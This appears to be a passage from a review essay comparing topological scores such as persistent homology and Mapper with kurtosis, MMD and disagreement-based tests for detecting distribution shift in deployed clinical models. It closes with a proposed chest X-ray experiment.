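The inner expression is a point's squared distance from the mean μ, standardised by the covariance Σ. Kurtosis is smallest when all points are equally far from the centre. In the plane, it is 4 for a circle and 5.33 for a filled disc. Another score, radial KS, applies the KS test to the same standardised distances.

Kaleche set thresholds on 2,000 unaltered windows and measured recall, the share of 200 altered windows that each score detected.

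| Score | Recall at 5% false positives | Recall at 1% false positives | Milliseconds per window |
|---|---|---|---|
| First persistence landscape | 0.06 | 0.00 | 4.64 |
| Total persistence | 0.94 | 0.75 | 4.64 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Kurtosis | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Radial KS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| MMD with a matched bandwidth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The first landscape did no better than chance, while total persistence, calculated from the same diagrams, detected most of the changes. Persistence entropy and the bottleneck distance fell in between, with recalls of 0.42 and 0.28 at the 1% rate. Kurtosis detected every change in less than a hundredth of the time persistence took. That ratio would change with window size, and the times exclude the PCA step.

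MMD's performance depended heavily on its bandwidth. With the usual median rule, its AUC was 0.60, compared with 0.99 for total persistence. With a bandwidth of a quarter of the median or less, MMD reached 1.00. An analyst who used only the default would have wrongly concluded that topological scores were far better than kernel tests.

How quickly a monitor raises an alarm also matters. Kaleche set each detector to raise one false alarm per 100 unaltered windows on average, then introduced the change in 25 streams. Total persistence, kurtosis, radial KS and MMD at a quarter of the median all raised an alarm in the first altered window of every stream. The first landscape raised an alarm within 20 windows in only 40% of streams. The thresholds came from 120 windows, too few to estimate a 1-in-100 false alarm rate precisely.

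Against an adversary that adapted to the simpler statistics, kurtosis and total persistence both mostly failed, while MMD with a matched bandwidth still worked.

The source is a preprint by one independent researcher. The experiments used only text and PCA, and they tested persistent homology rather than Mapper. The main alteration was artificial and changed how far points lie from the centre, which kurtosis measures directly. Kaleche publishes the code and withdraws several earlier criticisms of persistence that turned out to apply only to the landscape. The results are good evidence that topological scores should be compared with strong baselines, but they don't give a general ranking of detectors.

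*Where Do Two Populations of Persistence Diagrams Differ?* (2026) found that the power of MMD depended on how the diagrams were summarized in one simulated design with 30 diagrams per population. MMD on a learned embedding of the diagrams had a power of 0.67 for a small shift and 0.91 for the largest, while MMD on landscapes stayed at about 0.05, the rejection rate expected with no shift.

### Fine features and high moments

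Kaleche also gives a theoretical reason why simple statistics are often enough but sometimes can't be. A moment of order N is the average of a product of N coordinates. The mean uses order one, the covariance order two and kurtosis order four. Any statistic built from moments up to order N averages a polynomial of degree N over the data, and such a polynomial cannot change very sharply over a short distance.

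Suppose the data lie between −1 and 1 in each direction, and a feature of width ε contains a fraction f of them. A polynomial of degree N can be larger on the feature than elsewhere by a factor of at most about exp(2Nε). To make the feature stand out, this factor must reach 1/f, so

$$N\ge\frac{\log(1/f)}{2\varepsilon}$$

Detecting a feature that contains 10% of the data requires moments of at least order 4 if its width is 0.3, and at least order 39 if its width is 0.03. Making a feature narrower raises this minimum order much more than making it rarer does. The bound applies only to polynomial statistics, not to a Gaussian-kernel MMD, and it doesn't guarantee that any given order is enough.

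Distributions with different topology can have the same low-order moments. One example is an annulus, a disc with a hole in the middle, whose points have random directions and distances from the centre drawn uniformly between 0.2954 and 1. It matches a filled disc of radius 0.96 in every moment up to the fourth, so kurtosis cannot distinguish the two even with unlimited data. In samples of 1,200 points, however, the longest loop lifetime was 0.455 for the annulus and 0.118 for the disc.

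Kaleche also proves more generally that, for any number b, some set of b nested spherical shells matches a solid ball in every moment up to order 4b − 2. No fixed list of moments can therefore replace persistent homology. For example, three shells can match the ball up to order 10, but persistent homology can in principle find all three cavities in one diagram.

By this argument, topology can carry information that moments lack, but a Gaussian-kernel MMD can detect the same differences with enough data. The test should detect a feature best when the kernel's bandwidth is about the feature's width. In 26 experiments with planted features of known size, the best bandwidth had a median of 1.12 times the feature's width, with the middle half between 1.01 and 1.52. But a hospital doesn't know the width of a shift it hasn't found. Kaleche's method for estimating the width needs altered windows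 to compare with normal ones, and it overestimates the width, so Kaleche halves the result.

### Detecting shifts that don't matter

More powerful tests can raise more alarms about harmless changes. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies networks pre-trained to make predictions from tables, gives four examples, including data on hospital readmissions and bank marketing. On all four datasets, MMD and four other scores separated the reference from the target with an AUC of at least 0.9, but accuracy fell by less than about 4.8 percentage points, the paper's threshold for harm. CALD, the paper's own test, also reported shifts on these datasets.

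Distance in feature space does not reliably indicate how much a shift reduces accuracy either. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) studied classifiers that look for security flaws in software. Accuracy generally fell as code moved further from the training data. Code from a different period lay farthest away, yet the classifier was more accurate on it (57.4%) than on code from unfamiliar projects (51.7%). A topological score based on the same distances could wrongly rank the change of period as more harmful than the change of project.

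Betthauser and colleagues tried to set the threshold at the point where shift becomes harmful. They added noise to the reference vectors until too few points kept the same nearest neighbours, then used the distance just before that point as the threshold. This suits a search engine that retrieves neighbours, but a classifier's accuracy can hold steady when neighbours change, or drop when they don't. The rule flagged MNIST's own test set even though accuracy on it was only one point lower.

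Another approach is to ask whether plausible alternative models disagree on the new data. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) train a network with a probability distribution over the weights of its last layer. They draw K alternative sets of predictions for m patients and record the largest disagreement with the main model:

$$\phi=\max_{k\le K}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\left[\hat y_i^{(k)}\ne\bar y_i\right]$$

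Here ȳᵢ is the main model's prediction for patient i, and the other term is the k-th alternative. Repeating this on samples of held-out reference data gives the null distribution. The method raises an alarm if φ for the new patients reaches the 95th percentile of that distribution. They report few alarms for harmless shifts and prove, under assumptions about the shift, that the method can separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, after a pure concept shift, all the models could agree and be wrong.

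Detectron, an older disagreement test, may suit small hospitals. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) describes it as needing little tuning and performing best with fewer than 100 samples.

Other methods measure performance more directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks the model's average loss over time and alerts only if that loss goes too far above the normal level. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues reproduce an observed shift on labelled baseline data to estimate its effect in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). They separate changes in the population from faults in the data pipeline, because the same shift can come from either. In experiments with simulated faults, this generally improved their estimates of current performance and of the gain from a repair.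 Topological scores have no comparable link to accuracy unless the analyst adds labels or predictions.

### The case for topology

Topological scores may detect fine or multi-scale structure that simpler statistics miss. The nested shells support this in theory, but the evidence from real data is weaker. Datta and colleagues found only short-lived loops in image features, and Kaleche found no more loop structure in raw text embeddings than in a Gaussian cloud. Kaleche's main experiment did not involve fine or multi-scale structure, so it does not settle whether topology has this advantage.

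Fine loops are also hard to find in small samples. Suppose six patients in a window of 200 form a regular hexagon of radius 0.05. Its loop appears at a distance of 0.05 and vanishes at 0.087, so it lasts 0.037. The longest accidental loop in Kaleche's disc lasted about three times as long, even with 1,200 points. To distinguish a fine loop from noise, the analyst needs many points on the loop itself.

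A second argument for persistent homology is that it needs no bandwidth. This is an advantage over MMD with the median bandwidth, a common default that did much worse. But the analyst still has to choose a summary, and the wrong choice reduced recall from 0.75 to zero. Kurtosis, radial KS and energy distance also need no bandwidth, and an analyst can avoid choosing a single bandwidth for MMD by running it at several and using the largest standardised value as the permutation statistic. The argument doesn't apply to Mapper, which has many settings.

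The best argument for Mapper is that its graph shows where the change lies. However, the kernel calculation behind MMD can also give every point a score:

$$w(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}k(x,x_i)-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}k(x,y_j)$$

A positive score means the reference is more concentrated around x than the target is. In the ring example with σ = 1, the score is 0.15 at the top, where the target has no points, and −0.11 at the bottom. The kernel test therefore locates the gap without building a graph. Rabanser and colleagues found the examples a classifier was most confident about useful for describing shifts, but had little success tracing an MMD or KS result back to individual images.

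When labels are available, *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) provides tests for subgroups in which a model's performance has fallen. The tests control false detections in large samples and can identify which variables explain the loss, but they work mainly on tabular data. To find subgroups among images or texts, the analyst must first name concepts that describe them. Mapper could help because its nodes group similar patients before anyone has named what they share. It could also show whether the unusual patients form one group or several, which neither the kernel scores nor the classifier's ranking shows, but ordinary clustering might do this equally well.

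### A direct comparison

An experiment could settle much of this by giving every method the same patients and the same features:

1. Take last-layer features of held-out chest X-rays from a pneumonia classifier and from an encoder trained without labels. Fix all settings on separate reference data.
2. Create shifts whose location is known. Remove one group of patients, add an unfamiliar group that makes up 1%, 5% or 20% of the target, double the share with pneumonia, and add a scanner effect to some of the images. Include comparisons with no shift and a real second hospital.
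3. Run the pooled Mapper test with the largest standardised node deviation, MMD with the largest standardised value over five bandwidths, and a logistic regression classifier test. Use samples of 100, 500 and 2,000 patients from each population.
4. Run the node test again on ordinary k-means clusters of about the same size as the Mapper nodes.
5. Compute every p-value with 999 shuffles of patients, repeating any step that depends on the population labels. For the classifier, this means training it again after each shuffle.
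6. Repeat each no-shift comparison 1,000 times and each planted shift 500 times, with new patients where possible.

With 1,000 repeats, the standard error of a 5% false-positive rate is 0.7 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a badly calibrated method. With 500 repeats, the standard error of a power near 50% is about 2.2 points. The true uncertainty is larger if the pool of patients is too small for the repeats to use independent samples.

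The k-means comparison would show whether Mapper's overlapping slices help. If k-means clusters detect the same shifts at the same rate, Mapper's power comes from counting patients in small regions, and its edges contribute nothing to detection. Adding total persistence would show whether loops and gaps contain information that is not in the counts.

To compare how well the methods locate a shift, the researchers would use each one to select the 50 patients most affected by it, then count how many belong to the planted group. When a group is missing from the target, the 50 patients would have to come from the reference. With correct diagnoses for the target patients, the researchers could also check whether the model makes more errors in the regions each method flags.

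Mapper could have less power than MMD and still be useful if it explains shifts better. To test this, researchers could show radiologists images from a flagged Mapper node, images from a k-means cluster, or the classifier's most confident examples, without telling them which method chose the images. The researchers would then compare how often and how quickly radiologists identify the planted cause of the shift with each method.
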